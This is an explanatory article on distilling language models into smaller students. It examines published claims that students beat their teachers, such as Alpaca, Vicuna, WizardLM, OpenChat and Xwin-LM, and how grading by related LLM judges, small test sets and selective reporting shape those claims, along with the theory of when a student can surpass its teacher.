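# Do distilled AI models beat their teachers? Claims that rest on grading by related models

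## How a student model is trained and how another model grades it

In knowledge distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, distillation mostly means collecting text that a strong model wrote and training a weaker model on it. Developers sometimes report that the student matches or even beats its teacher, which seems surprising because the student learned by copying the teacher. But the grade behind such a report often comes from another language model, in some cases the teacher itself or a closely related model, and "beats" can mean several things.

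### Making a student

The idea is older than chatbots. By the account in *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, Bucilua and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a way to compress a large classifier into a small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as on the right answers. A classifier given a photograph of a BMW assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Those ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises, and the bare answer "BMW" leaves it out. The teacher computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

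$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ above its usual value of 1 flattens the distribution, making the small probabilities large enough to learn from. On images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher made 67.

A language model writes text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and at each step the teacher computes a probability for every possible token. Training a student on these probabilities is called "white-box" distillation and requires access to the teacher's internals. Outsiders usually get only the finished text from a proprietary model, so they have to train the student on that alone, which is called "black-box" distillation. A student trained this way is called an imitation model.

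*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) shows each step. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted the teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to produce more. This yielded 52,000 instructions with the teacher's answers, for under $500. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, by continuing its training on this narrower set of examples. The run took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100.

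Fine-tuning of this sort has a simple objective. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the procedure adjusts the student to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student assigns to each next token of the teacher's answer. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same thing. Nothing in it depends on whether the answer is true, so copying the teacher's mistakes lowers it just as copying the teacher's facts does. *SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative, still describes this as the dominant approach when developers have only a teacher's text.

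The text can also come from conversations that other people have had with the teacher. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, made *Vicuna* (2023), a student with 13 billion parameters, by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a public website. The fine-tuning cost around $300. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of broad imitation, which aims at the teacher's whole range of behaviour, from imitation of a single task, such as labelling the sentiment of tweets. Broad imitation needs much more varied data.

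A model can also supply preferences instead of text. The training data are then pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. One common method, direct preference optimisation, trains on these pairs without a separate model to score answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026, an overview for engineers). The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a recent coding model, used preferences to choose fine-tuning data. They sampled several candidate answers to each request from their strongest in-house models, and a judging model compared every pair (six comparisons for four candidates) against a checklist that included factual accuracy and conversational style (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). The resulting ranking shaped the fine-tuning data, so a judging model can influence a student even if it writes none of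 the training text.

### Scores, ratios and win rates

An answer key can settle an arithmetic problem, but not which of two travel posts about Hawaii is more engaging. Writing such a post is one of the sample tasks in the benchmark from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). People can rate the answers, but this is slow and expensive. A strong language model does it quickly and gives a written reason with each grade. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But that figure is an average over many comparisons, and a judge could reach it while consistently favoring one particular model.

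The simplest format is a score, typically out of ten, for a single answer. It scales well, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes. In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They dealt with this by asking twice and counting a win only if the same answer won in both positions. Either format can include a reference solution. In a test on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted the wrong answer 14 times out of 20 without a reference and 3 times with one.

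Developers then combine the grades into a headline number. One way is to add up the scores and divide the student's total by the teacher's. Another is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the student's answer, with ties counted as half. The two numbers look alike and measure different things. Take ten questions and two imaginary students:

| Model | Scores on ten questions | Total | Share of teacher's total | Win rate against teacher |
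|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9 on all ten | 90 | – | – |
| Student A | 8 on nine, 9 on one | 81 | 90% | 5% |
| Student B | 10 on five, 7 on one, 6 on four | 81 | 90% | 50% |

Both students have "90% of the teacher's quality". Student A never beats the teacher on a question and ties it on one. Student B wins as often as it loses, for a win rate of 50%, but it loses by larger margins than it wins by.

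The title of the Vicuna announcement included the phrase "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored Vicuna and ChatGPT side by side on 80 questions, and the totals were 638 and 693, a ratio of 92%. But GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's on only 45% of those questions. That figure includes ties, so Vicuna's win rate was at most 45%.

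Ratios between models' total scores run high because judges seldom give low scores. Alpaca's total was 83% of Vicuna's, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. A model's total also depends on which model it is graded alongside. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 alongside ChatGPT to 704 alongside Alpaca, because GPT-4 graded two answers at a time and Alpaca's weaker answers made Vicuna's look better.

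A win rate is easier to interpret if the sample is large enough. In *What should post-training optimize?* (2026), the judge DeepSeek-v4 Pro preferred a new training method's answers on 152 of 250 prompts and an older method's on the other 98, for a win rate of 60.8%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the new method's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Taori and colleagues reported 90 wins for Alpaca and 89 for its teacher. Alpaca's win rate was therefore 50.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 58%, which is consistent with a modest lead for either model.

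### Who is compared with whom

A test of this kind involves a teacher, a student, a judge, and a baseline, which is the model whose answers the judge compares with the student's. A single model may fill more than one of these roles. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) distilled OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat into Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, was the judge and also wrote the baseline answers. On the main test, the student's average score (not a win rate) was 52.1 and the teacher's was 51.7. Ye and colleagues called the two models comparable.

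Before any distillation, the 14-billion-parameter model already scored 50.0 on the main test, and on a separate set of 80 questions it scored 50.0 to GPT-5-Chat's 49.9. A test that scores an undistilled small model about the same as GPT-5-Chat is probably not sensitive enough to rank a student against its teacher. Ye and colleagues also had human raters compare the student with its undistilled version and with a version made by ordinary fine-tuning, but not with the teacher.

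GPT-4o is a related judge here, because it belongs to the same model family as the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, set out three ways in which a judge can be related to the model that wrote a student's training data:

- They are the same model, so whatever preferences shaped the training text also shape the grades.
- One inherits from the other. Its developers either fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's outputs. This can run in either direction.
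- They belong to the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, and so share a design and much of their original training data.

Such a judge may give the student credit for resembling it, either because the judge generally favours text like its own (self-preference) or because the student has picked up the teacher's style and wording from its training data (preference leakage).

Testers can't always tell whether a judge is related to the model it grades. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the web pages used to train their base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, though they had not deliberately included any. Other links may be deliberate and undisclosed. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on data extracted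 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Benchmarks often compare a student with a baseline other than its teacher. The original version of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark, compares every model with text-davinci-003, so a high win rate shows only that the judge prefers the student to text-davinci-003. Running the teacher through the same benchmark helps, but the student can get a higher win rate than the teacher and still lose to it in a direct comparison. Suppose the baseline deserves a 5 on each of ten questions and the student a 6 on each, while the teacher deserves a 9 on eight of them and a 4 on the other two. The student's win rate against the baseline is then 100% and the teacher's is 80%, even though the teacher beats the student on eight of the ten questions.

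### Four meanings of "beats the teacher"

Even a direct comparison does not settle what the student is better at. The weakest claim is that a model judge prefers the student's answers, which is what the scores from Ye and colleagues support. Another claim is that people prefer them. Alpaca's 90 to 89 result is evidence of this kind, since the project's five student authors compared the answers without knowing which model had written which. A third claim is that the student is more accurate on one task, which has to be checked against known solutions or tests that a program must pass. The broadest claim is that the student is more capable overall, which would require results on many tasks, including ones that its training data barely covered.

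Raters can judge a student model's answers favorably even when training hasn't made it more accurate. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's outputs, and crowdworkers in a blind comparison rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. (With ties counted as half, the win rate could be anywhere from 35% to 70%.) Yet training on 100,000 ChatGPT outputs from a broad mix of prompts did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with known answers. Training only on ChatGPT's answers to questions of that type raised accuracy sharply. A narrow gain like this could in principle let a student beat its teacher on one benchmark while remaining well behind on most others.

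## The published claims: who said a student beat its teacher, and on what test

Some developers report that their student matches its teacher, others that it wins on part of a test, and a few that it wins overall. Seven claims published between 2023 and 2025 cover this range. Among these, only Xwin-LM's developers announced that their student had beaten its strongest teacher on a whole benchmark. GPT-4 was both the teacher and the judge, and on a different benchmark GPT-4 scored the student well below itself.

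### Students level with their teachers

Alpaca nearly tied with its teacher, text-davinci-003, winning 90 comparisons to 89. The project's student authors, not a model, picked the winners. They used an existing set of prompts about everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them and that their test may have been too small and too narrow. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than its teacher, so they were not claiming the two were equally accurate.

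Two weeks later LMSYS argued that strong chatbots answer these prompts so well that people have trouble telling them apart. If so, a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. To test Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 harder questions and grade the answers. GPT-4 belongs to the same family as the ChatGPT models that Vicuna copied, so the judge was related to the teacher. LMSYS described Vicuna's quality as "on par with ChatGPT", although GPT-4 scored ChatGPT higher on 55% of the questions.

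*QLoRA* (2023), a paper on a cheaper way to fine-tune models, includes a retest of Vicuna with human raters as well as GPT-4. It reports Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model rated $d$ points above another should win this share of their contests:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

On LMSYS's 80 questions, the human raters put Vicuna 68 points ahead of ChatGPT, which implies Vicuna would win about 60% of the time. GPT-4's ratings put Vicuna 8 points ahead (51%) on the same questions, but 79 points behind (39%) on a set of 953 user messages.

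The human raters scored Vicuna more favourably than GPT-4 did. One would expect the opposite if favouritism by a related judge explained Vicuna's good showing, though ChatGPT is also related to GPT-4, so some of the favouritism may cancel out. Changing the prompts changed the result more than changing the judge did.

The headline claim in *QLoRA* concerns a different model, Guanaco, which reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on these 80 questions with GPT-4 as judge. Guanaco doesn't count as a student here, because its training conversations came from a crowdsourced collection whose rules forbid the use of GPT models. Its score still shows that a model could nearly match ChatGPT on this test without having copied ChatGPT or GPT-4. A student's high score therefore need not come from preference leakage, since the questions may just be easy for a decent chatbot to answer well.

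Ye and colleagues more recently claimed that their student model matched its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But their test barely distinguished the teacher from the small model before distillation, the same weakness LMSYS saw in Alpaca's test.

### A win on the hardest prompts

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced a way of making training prompts harder. ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps, and then answered the new versions. This produced 250,000 examples, and the team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them. Ten annotators then ranked the model's answers to 218 prompts against those of ChatGPT and two other models, without knowing which model had written each answer.

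Overall, the annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 40.8% of cases and WizardLM's in 28.0%, which gives WizardLM a win rate of about 44% when ties count as half a win. On prompts with a difficulty of 8 or more out of 10, WizardLM led 42.9% to 35.0%, a win rate of about 54%. The abstract highlights the result on hard prompts and mentions only that the model "still lags behind ChatGPT in some aspects".

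A student that practised on hard instructions might well do better on them, but the 7.9-point gap is statistically fragile. If the prompts were spread evenly over the ten levels, about 65 would have been in the hard group. With each prompt counted as one verdict, the standard error on the gap would be around 11 points.

GPT-4, the related judge, rated WizardLM lower against ChatGPT than the human annotators did, as with Vicuna. It gave WizardLM 78% of ChatGPT's score on average and about 88% on the hard prompts, so ChatGPT won on both. The team's explanation was that people like tidy, vivid formatting and give extra credit for code that runs.

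### Students ahead overall

In July 2023 the OpenChat project announced a student with "105.7% of ChatGPT score" on the 80 Vicuna questions, again with GPT-4 as judge. The project had trained LLaMA 13B on about 6,000 conversations with GPT-4, so it was claiming that the student beat an older and weaker OpenAI model, not its teacher. The same page lists an AlpacaEval win rate of 80.9% against text-davinci-003. Published figures for ChatGPT on that benchmark range from 86.1% to 93.4%, so the student trailed ChatGPT on AlpacaEval's 805 questions.

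The project's later model did have ChatGPT as a teacher. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 shared conversations, about 6,000 of them with GPT-4 and the rest with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They gave the GPT-4 answers ten times the weight of the others and put a different tag in front of each kind. At test time the student always received the GPT-4 tag, which prompted it to answer as GPT-4 would.

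GPT-4 then judged the student against GPT-3.5. The student's win rate was 85.0% on the Vicuna questions and 57.5% on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that includes reasoning and mathematics. On AlpacaEval, the student beat text-davinci-003 on 89.5% of prompts, compared with 86.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did better than the student on all three tests. The student had therefore beaten only the weaker of its two teachers, after learning mainly to imitate the stronger one. This could easily happen even with an unbiased judge.

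The paper's less prominent results are more informative about related judges. Wang and colleagues also trained the same base model in the ordinary way on the GPT-3.5 conversations alone. This student's win rate against GPT-3.5 was 16.9% on MT-bench and 35.0% on the Vicuna questions, so a judge from the teacher's family does not guarantee the student a win, or even a close result. A version trained only on the GPT-4 conversations had a win rate against GPT-3.5 of 33.4% on MT-bench and 84.4% on the Vicuna questions. The student, opponent and judge were the same on both tests, so the winner depended on which 80 questions the team used.

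They also checked whether the choice of judge mattered by regrading AlpacaEval with GPT-3.5 and with Claude 2, which is made by a different company, Anthropic. Their main student stayed among the top three models with both judges, so its good standing on that benchmark did not depend only on having GPT-4 as the judge. However, a top-three place is a weaker result than a win over a particular teacher.

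Xwin-LM's *Xwin LM 70B V0.1*, a release page from September 2023, makes the boldest claim in the group. It presents a 70-billion-parameter student as the first model to surpass GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 95.57% against text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues list GPT-4 at 95.3%, so the lead was about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly two prompts out of 805. The page also gives a win rate of 60.61% against GPT-4 itself. If that figure comes from the same 805 prompts, its standard error is under 2 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a win rate that far above 50%.

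Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Xwin-LM*, describe how the team built such models. GPT-4 had a part at almost every stage:

- GPT-4's answers in 6,206 conversations served as the first training text.
- GPT-4 compared about 240,000 pairs of the student's own answers and marked the better one. A separate reward model learned to predict these choices.
- The student wrote 64 answers to each of 96,277 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and the student trained on the ranking.
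- GPT-4 judged the finished student.

After the first stage, ordinary distillation, the largest student's win rate on AlpacaEval was 92.5%, below all three versions of GPT-4 in the comparison (93.8%, 94.8% and 97.7%). The team then trained the student towards GPT-4's preferences. Training on the top-ranked answers raised its win rate to 95.8%, and training on better and worse answers together raised it to 96.9%, both above two of the GPT-4 versions.

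A judge that simply favoured its own text should have picked GPT-4's answers over the student's in the head-to-head comparison. It seems more likely that the student had learned what GPT-4 scores highly and produced it more reliably than GPT-4 did. Ni and colleagues support the part about reliability with their finding that the best of 64 answers from the student scored about the same before and after the later stages, while a single answer scored higher afterwards. Whether that counts as a real improvement depends on how well GPT-4's preferences track quality.

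The MT-bench results give some reason for doubt. GPT-4 was the judge there too, and the final student averaged 7.90 out of 10, below GPT-3.5 Turbo at 8.39 and the three versions of GPT-4, which scored between 8.96 and 9.32. AlpacaEval also separates strong models poorly, because almost all of them beat text-davinci-003 more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and one version of GPT-4 are only 0.4 points apart on it.

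Ni and colleagues raised the possibility that their judge was biased. In one comparison, training on GPT-4's answers gave a win rate 9.63 points higher than training on a slightly larger set from GPT-3.5. They suggested that GPT-4's answers might be better training data, or that the GPT-4 judge might favour models fine-tuned on its own outputs. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

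The table sets the seven claims side by side. "Human check" means that people compared the student with its teacher.

| Student | Teacher | Judge | Prompts | Baseline | Result | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B (Taori and colleagues) | text-davinci-003 | Five student authors | 179 comparisons with a winner | The teacher | 90 wins to 89 | The test itself |
| Vicuna 13B (LMSYS) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 80 | The teacher | 92% of the teacher's score; equal or better on 45% | Later, in *QLoRA*: Vicuna ahead by 68 Elo points |
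| WizardLM 7B (*WizardLM*) | ChatGPT | Ten annotators | 218 | The teacher | 28.0% wins to 40.8%; on hard prompts, 42.9% to 35.0% | The test itself |
| OpenChat 13B, July 2023 (OpenChat) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 80 | ChatGPT | 105.7% of ChatGPT's score | None reported |
| OpenChat 13B, September 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 80 on MT-bench; 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-3.5 | Win rates of 57.5% and 85.0% | None reported |
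| Xwin-LM 70B (Xwin-LM; Ni and colleagues) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | 95.57% in 2023, 96.9% in 2024; GPT-4 versions 93.8% to 97.7% | None in the 2024 paper |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Ye and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-4o | Main test set | GPT-4o | Score of 52.1 to the teacher's 51.7 | Raters, but not against the teacher |

A model from the teacher's family was the judge in five of the seven claims. The developers did not also have people compare the student with its teacher in any of those five.

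### How often developers make such claims

Nobody seems to have counted the claims that a student beat its teacher, or how many of them rest on a related judge. The closest thing is an appendix to Li and colleagues' paper on preference leakage. They looked at two leaderboards and one benchmark that use GPT-4 as the judge, and found models distilled from the GPT series, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, on all three. They also cite six studies that used the same model, or related ones, to produce training data and evaluate the result. They conclude from this that the problem is widespread.

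Six examples show that the practice exists, but not how common it is, because Li and colleagues do not report how many studies they looked through. Three of the six also share an author with the preference leakage paper, which suggests that the list began with work the team already knew. The list is also of studies with related judges, a much broader category than studies claiming that a student beat its teacher.

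A proper count would be hard to make. Li and colleagues point out that developers have publicly documented few teacher-student pairs, and that most leaderboards do not record the information needed to match them. Any count would miss students whose developers did not disclose the teacher.

It is possible to make a very small count within one paper, where the losers are visible as well as the winners. Wang and colleagues list six students with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT conversations or from text by GPT-3.5, and compare each with GPT-3.5 on MT-bench. GPT-4 was the judge:

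| Student | Win rate against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.1 | 29.4% |
| WizardLM 1.0 | 33.1% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 37.2% |
| UltraLM | 37.2% |
| WizardLM 1.2 | 53.1% |
| OpenChat | 57.5% |

Two of the six students came out ahead. WizardLM 1.2 is arguably a cleaner case than OpenChat of a student scoring above its teacher, since the paper lists GPT-3.5 as the only source of its training data. Wang and colleagues do not single it out, however. Its lead on MT-bench alone is small enough to be chance, but it also beat GPT-3.5 on the Vicuna questions, with a win rate of 80.6%, and on AlpacaEval, by 89.2% to 86.1%. These six results can't be used to estimate how often students win in general, because one of the winners is the paper's own model and the team included the other five students because they were popular.

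Six of the seven main claims date back to 2023, but seven is too few to show whether such claims have become rarer. Some researchers now design their tests to avoid grading by related models. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small students, uses a panel of judges that excludes the teacher's and the student's model families. It also cites a distilled model that beats its teacher at extracting information from biomedical text, a task where testers can usually check the output against known answers.

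### What selective reporting does to the evidence

Even a complete list of published claims would not show how often students match their teachers, because a team whose student lost has less reason to announce the result. This bias can be large when tests are small. Suppose a student is slightly worse than its teacher and would win 45% of the time over a very large number of prompts, with no ties. On a test of 80 prompts, it has about a 16% chance of winning more than half. If twenty teams each tested one such student once, about three would see a win. If only those three published, every published result would show the student ahead even though its teacher was better.

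A single team can get the same effect by running several tests. With five independent sets of 80 prompts, this student has about a 57% chance of winning at least one. A test with 805 prompts is much less likely to mislead, since the student, as the weaker model, would win only about 0.2% of the time. But adding prompts doesn't correct a judge's bias. If a related judge adds ten points to the student's win rate, bringing it to 55%, a larger test will only give a more precise estimate of that inflated rate.

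Developers can also affect a result by choosing which scores to report. When GPT-4 graded Guanaco against ChatGPT, Guanaco's score was 96.7% of ChatGPT's with the answers in one order and 101.9% in the other. Reporting only the second figure would have made a near tie look like a win. Guanaco's developers reported both and recommended averaging them.

The choice of format can matter as much. OpenChat's page for version 3.2 of its model lists a narrow win over ChatGPT on MT-bench, with a win rate of 51.6%, but the same page shows the student clearly behind on average score on that benchmark, at 7.01 to ChatGPT's 7.94. The student may have lost by larger margins than it won by, or the judge may grade differently when given one answer at a time.

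Whether a student beats its teacher also depends on which score is used for the teacher. OpenChat's 89.5% on AlpacaEval is higher than the 86.1% that Wang and colleagues list for GPT-3.5, about level with the 89.4% on the version 3.2 page, and well below the 93.4% in the paper by Ni and colleagues. The three GPT-3.5 scores could all be correct, since they may come from different versions of the model, which OpenAI updated during 2023. A claim to have beaten "ChatGPT" is therefore incomplete without the version.

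Most of these teams published the numbers that count against their claims. The WizardLM paper gives the overall loss, LMSYS gave the 45% figure, and Ni and colleagues printed the MT-bench scores next to the AlpacaEval ones. The selection that readers can see is mostly in the headlines, and they can correct for it by reading the tables, but not for students that lost and never appeared in a paper. Researchers do have some incentive to publish losses, because a negative result about a popular method can attract attention, as Gudibande and colleagues' critique of imitation models did. But nobody knows how many failed students went unreported, so the number of published wins doesn't give a success rate.

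## What theory predicts about students, teachers and related judges

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would get the same score, so any lead must come from something other than copying. Researchers have identified several ways a student can become more accurate than its teacher. Each works only under certain conditions, and most leave the student with the teacher's systematic errors. A related judge may also prefer a student that is no more accurate than its teacher. A judge's preference for its own text would mostly favor the teacher, so it usually doesn't explain why the judge prefers the student.

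### Averaging out random errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, begin with a case where imitation cannot help. Suppose $k$ sources answer the same questions and a student learns their combined behaviour exactly. Its probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ is then the average of theirs:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

The student's expected score is the average of its sources' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. With only one teacher, the student's expected score equals the teacher's.

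This changes if the student answers at a temperature well below 1, where the most common answer gets nearly all the probability. The effect is like a majority vote, in which the right answer wins if the source gives it more often than any particular wrong answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a student can beat even a single source in this way, provided the source's errors are random.

The researchers tested the idea by training small models on records of chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at a rating of roughly 1,500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. The team attributes this to less varied moves in that model's training games, which left fewer random mistakes to cancel out.

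*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this with 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. GPT-2, a small early language model, answered over 80% of questions correctly after training on the experts' text. The experts' wrong answers were independent, so the right answer was usually still the most common. If the experts had shared a misconception, it would have been the most common answer instead. Repeated answers from a single teacher are especially likely to share a misconception.

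A worked example shows how much this matters. Take an imaginary teacher and a test with two kinds of question. On 70% of the questions, the teacher gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 30%, it is right only 20% of the time and otherwise gives one favourite wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55%. A student that always gives the teacher's commonest answer scores 70%:

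| | Questions the teacher usually gets right | Questions with a favourite wrong answer | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one answer | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| Student, teacher's commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Teacher, vote over very many answers | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The student gains 30 points on the first kind of question and loses 20 on the second, which it now always gets wrong. The teacher can reach the same 70% by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer. If each question has only two plausible answers, voting over 15 attempts gives about 67%. The student therefore beats a teacher that answers each question once, but not one that votes over many attempts.

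Ordinary fine-tuning alone doesn't produce this student, because it teaches the whole mix of answers, including mistakes. Developers also have to run the student at low temperature or train it only on majority answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of training "sharpening". It uses computation during training so that the model can give its most likely answer without having to search for it each time it is used.

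Changing the original model's temperature sometimes can't match the gain from training it on its own output. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained a model on its own unchecked programs, which raised its score on a coding benchmark from 42.4% to 55.3%. Tuning the original's temperature raised the score to 43.5% at best. Their explanation is that a program has some points where only one token is right and others where several approaches would work. A low temperature helps at the first and hurts at the second, so any single setting is a compromise. Training on samples with the unlikely tokens cut off can make the model favor one token more strongly where only one is right, while keeping several options likely elsewhere.

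Voting would not easily close that gap either. The original model solved 53.5% of the problems with five attempts at each, so even always picking the best of the five would leave it slightly behind the retrained model's single attempt.

A student with several teachers can also combine their strengths. Abreu and colleagues show that this works if each teacher produces more text on the subjects where it is accurate, since the student then learns each subject mostly from teachers that are accurate on it. A student may also combine a fact from one teacher with a fact from another to answer a question that neither teacher could. Most of the students in the published claims had only one teacher, or two from the same family, so they had less to combine.

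### Adding information the teacher did not have

Unlike a vote, which uses only the teacher's own answers, a checker adds outside information, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Developers sample several of the teacher's answers to each question, discard those that fail the check, and train the student on the rest. In the example above, ten answers to a question from the difficult group include at least one right answer 89% of the time. A perfect checker could find it, and the student would then learn the right answer instead of the wrong one chosen by a vote. Neither method helps with a question that the teacher never gets right.

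Real checkers make mistakes. If a teacher is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a fraction $a$ of right answers and $b$ of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If a teacher is right 55% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 79% of the accepted answers are right. That share would stay at 55% if the checker accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate.

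In simplified experiments, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) finds that training on a model's outputs after perfect filtering matches training on clean data, while filtering with a weaker checker generally gives worse results. For code, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that the student's gain grows roughly in proportion to the share of accepted programs that are correct. Filtering also removes training examples, so it may achieve little on easy tasks. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks on a computer, discarding failed attempts barely changed the score on one data set (56.0 to 56.4). On a harder one, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 with half the examples.

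A biased checker is worse than a merely unreliable one. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated rounds of this process, in which each new model trains on the filtered outputs of the last. Filtering helps at first because it removes random variation, but in the long run the model converges to whatever the checker marks as correct, even if that is wrong. Xwin-LM's developers used GPT-4's preferences as their checker. On this theory, their student should have moved towards those preferences, and GPT-4 also graded the final model.

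The extra information can also go into the teacher's prompt. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of the same model and showed one of them, the teacher, a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The student wrote an answer without seeing the rubric. At each point in that answer, the teacher computed its probabilities for the next token, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them.

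Seeing the rubric raised the models' scores by 31 to 46 percentage points. The students recovered about 20% of that gain on medical questions and 11% on science questions. They scored above the model they started from but well below the teacher that could see the rubric, so whether they "beat the teacher" depends on which version counts as the teacher. If the teacher can't use the rubric to improve its answers much, the student has little to learn from them.

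### Self-distillation as regularisation

A student can beat a teacher of identical design. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify images, then trained new networks of the same design to match them. The students made fewer errors than their teachers, but they also trained on the correct labels, so they weren't learning only from the teachers' outputs. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports that averaging several generations of such networks worked less well than averaging networks trained independently.

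Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain how retraining on a model's own predictions can help. They study a model that fits a curve to noisy data under regularisation, a penalty on complicated curves. The training labels can be split into component patterns, and fitting the curve multiplies each pattern by

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k+c}$$

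where $d_k$ is large for patterns that the penalty barely affects and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Self-distillation applies such a factor again in every round. Hold $c$ at 1 for simplicity. A pattern with $d_k=9$ keeps 90% of its size after the first fit, and one with $d_k=0.25$ keeps 20%. After one round of self-distillation they keep 81% and 4%.

Losing the weaker pattern has made the student more accurate than its teacher if that pattern was mostly noise, but not if it was a real feature of the data. After ten rounds even the stronger pattern is down to 31%, and the model fits the data too loosely. The student therefore beats its teacher only if the teacher has fitted too much noise and distillation stops early.

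Something similar happens when some of the original labels are wrong. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, found that a simple classifier improved mainly because its own predictions corrected some of the bad labels. The additional information in its probabilities contributed little. When there were no bad labels, the classifier improved by less than 0.4 percentage points.

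Chatbot distillation is closer to a setting where the student sees only the teacher's predictions on new inputs, without the original labels. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) shows that such a student can beat its teacher or do much worse. Blending the two models' predictions in the right proportions almost always improves on the teacher, but finding those proportions requires a small set of correct answers because the teacher's outputs alone don't contain enough information. These results are for much simpler models than chatbots, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be for a student like Vicuna.

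### Learning from a weaker teacher

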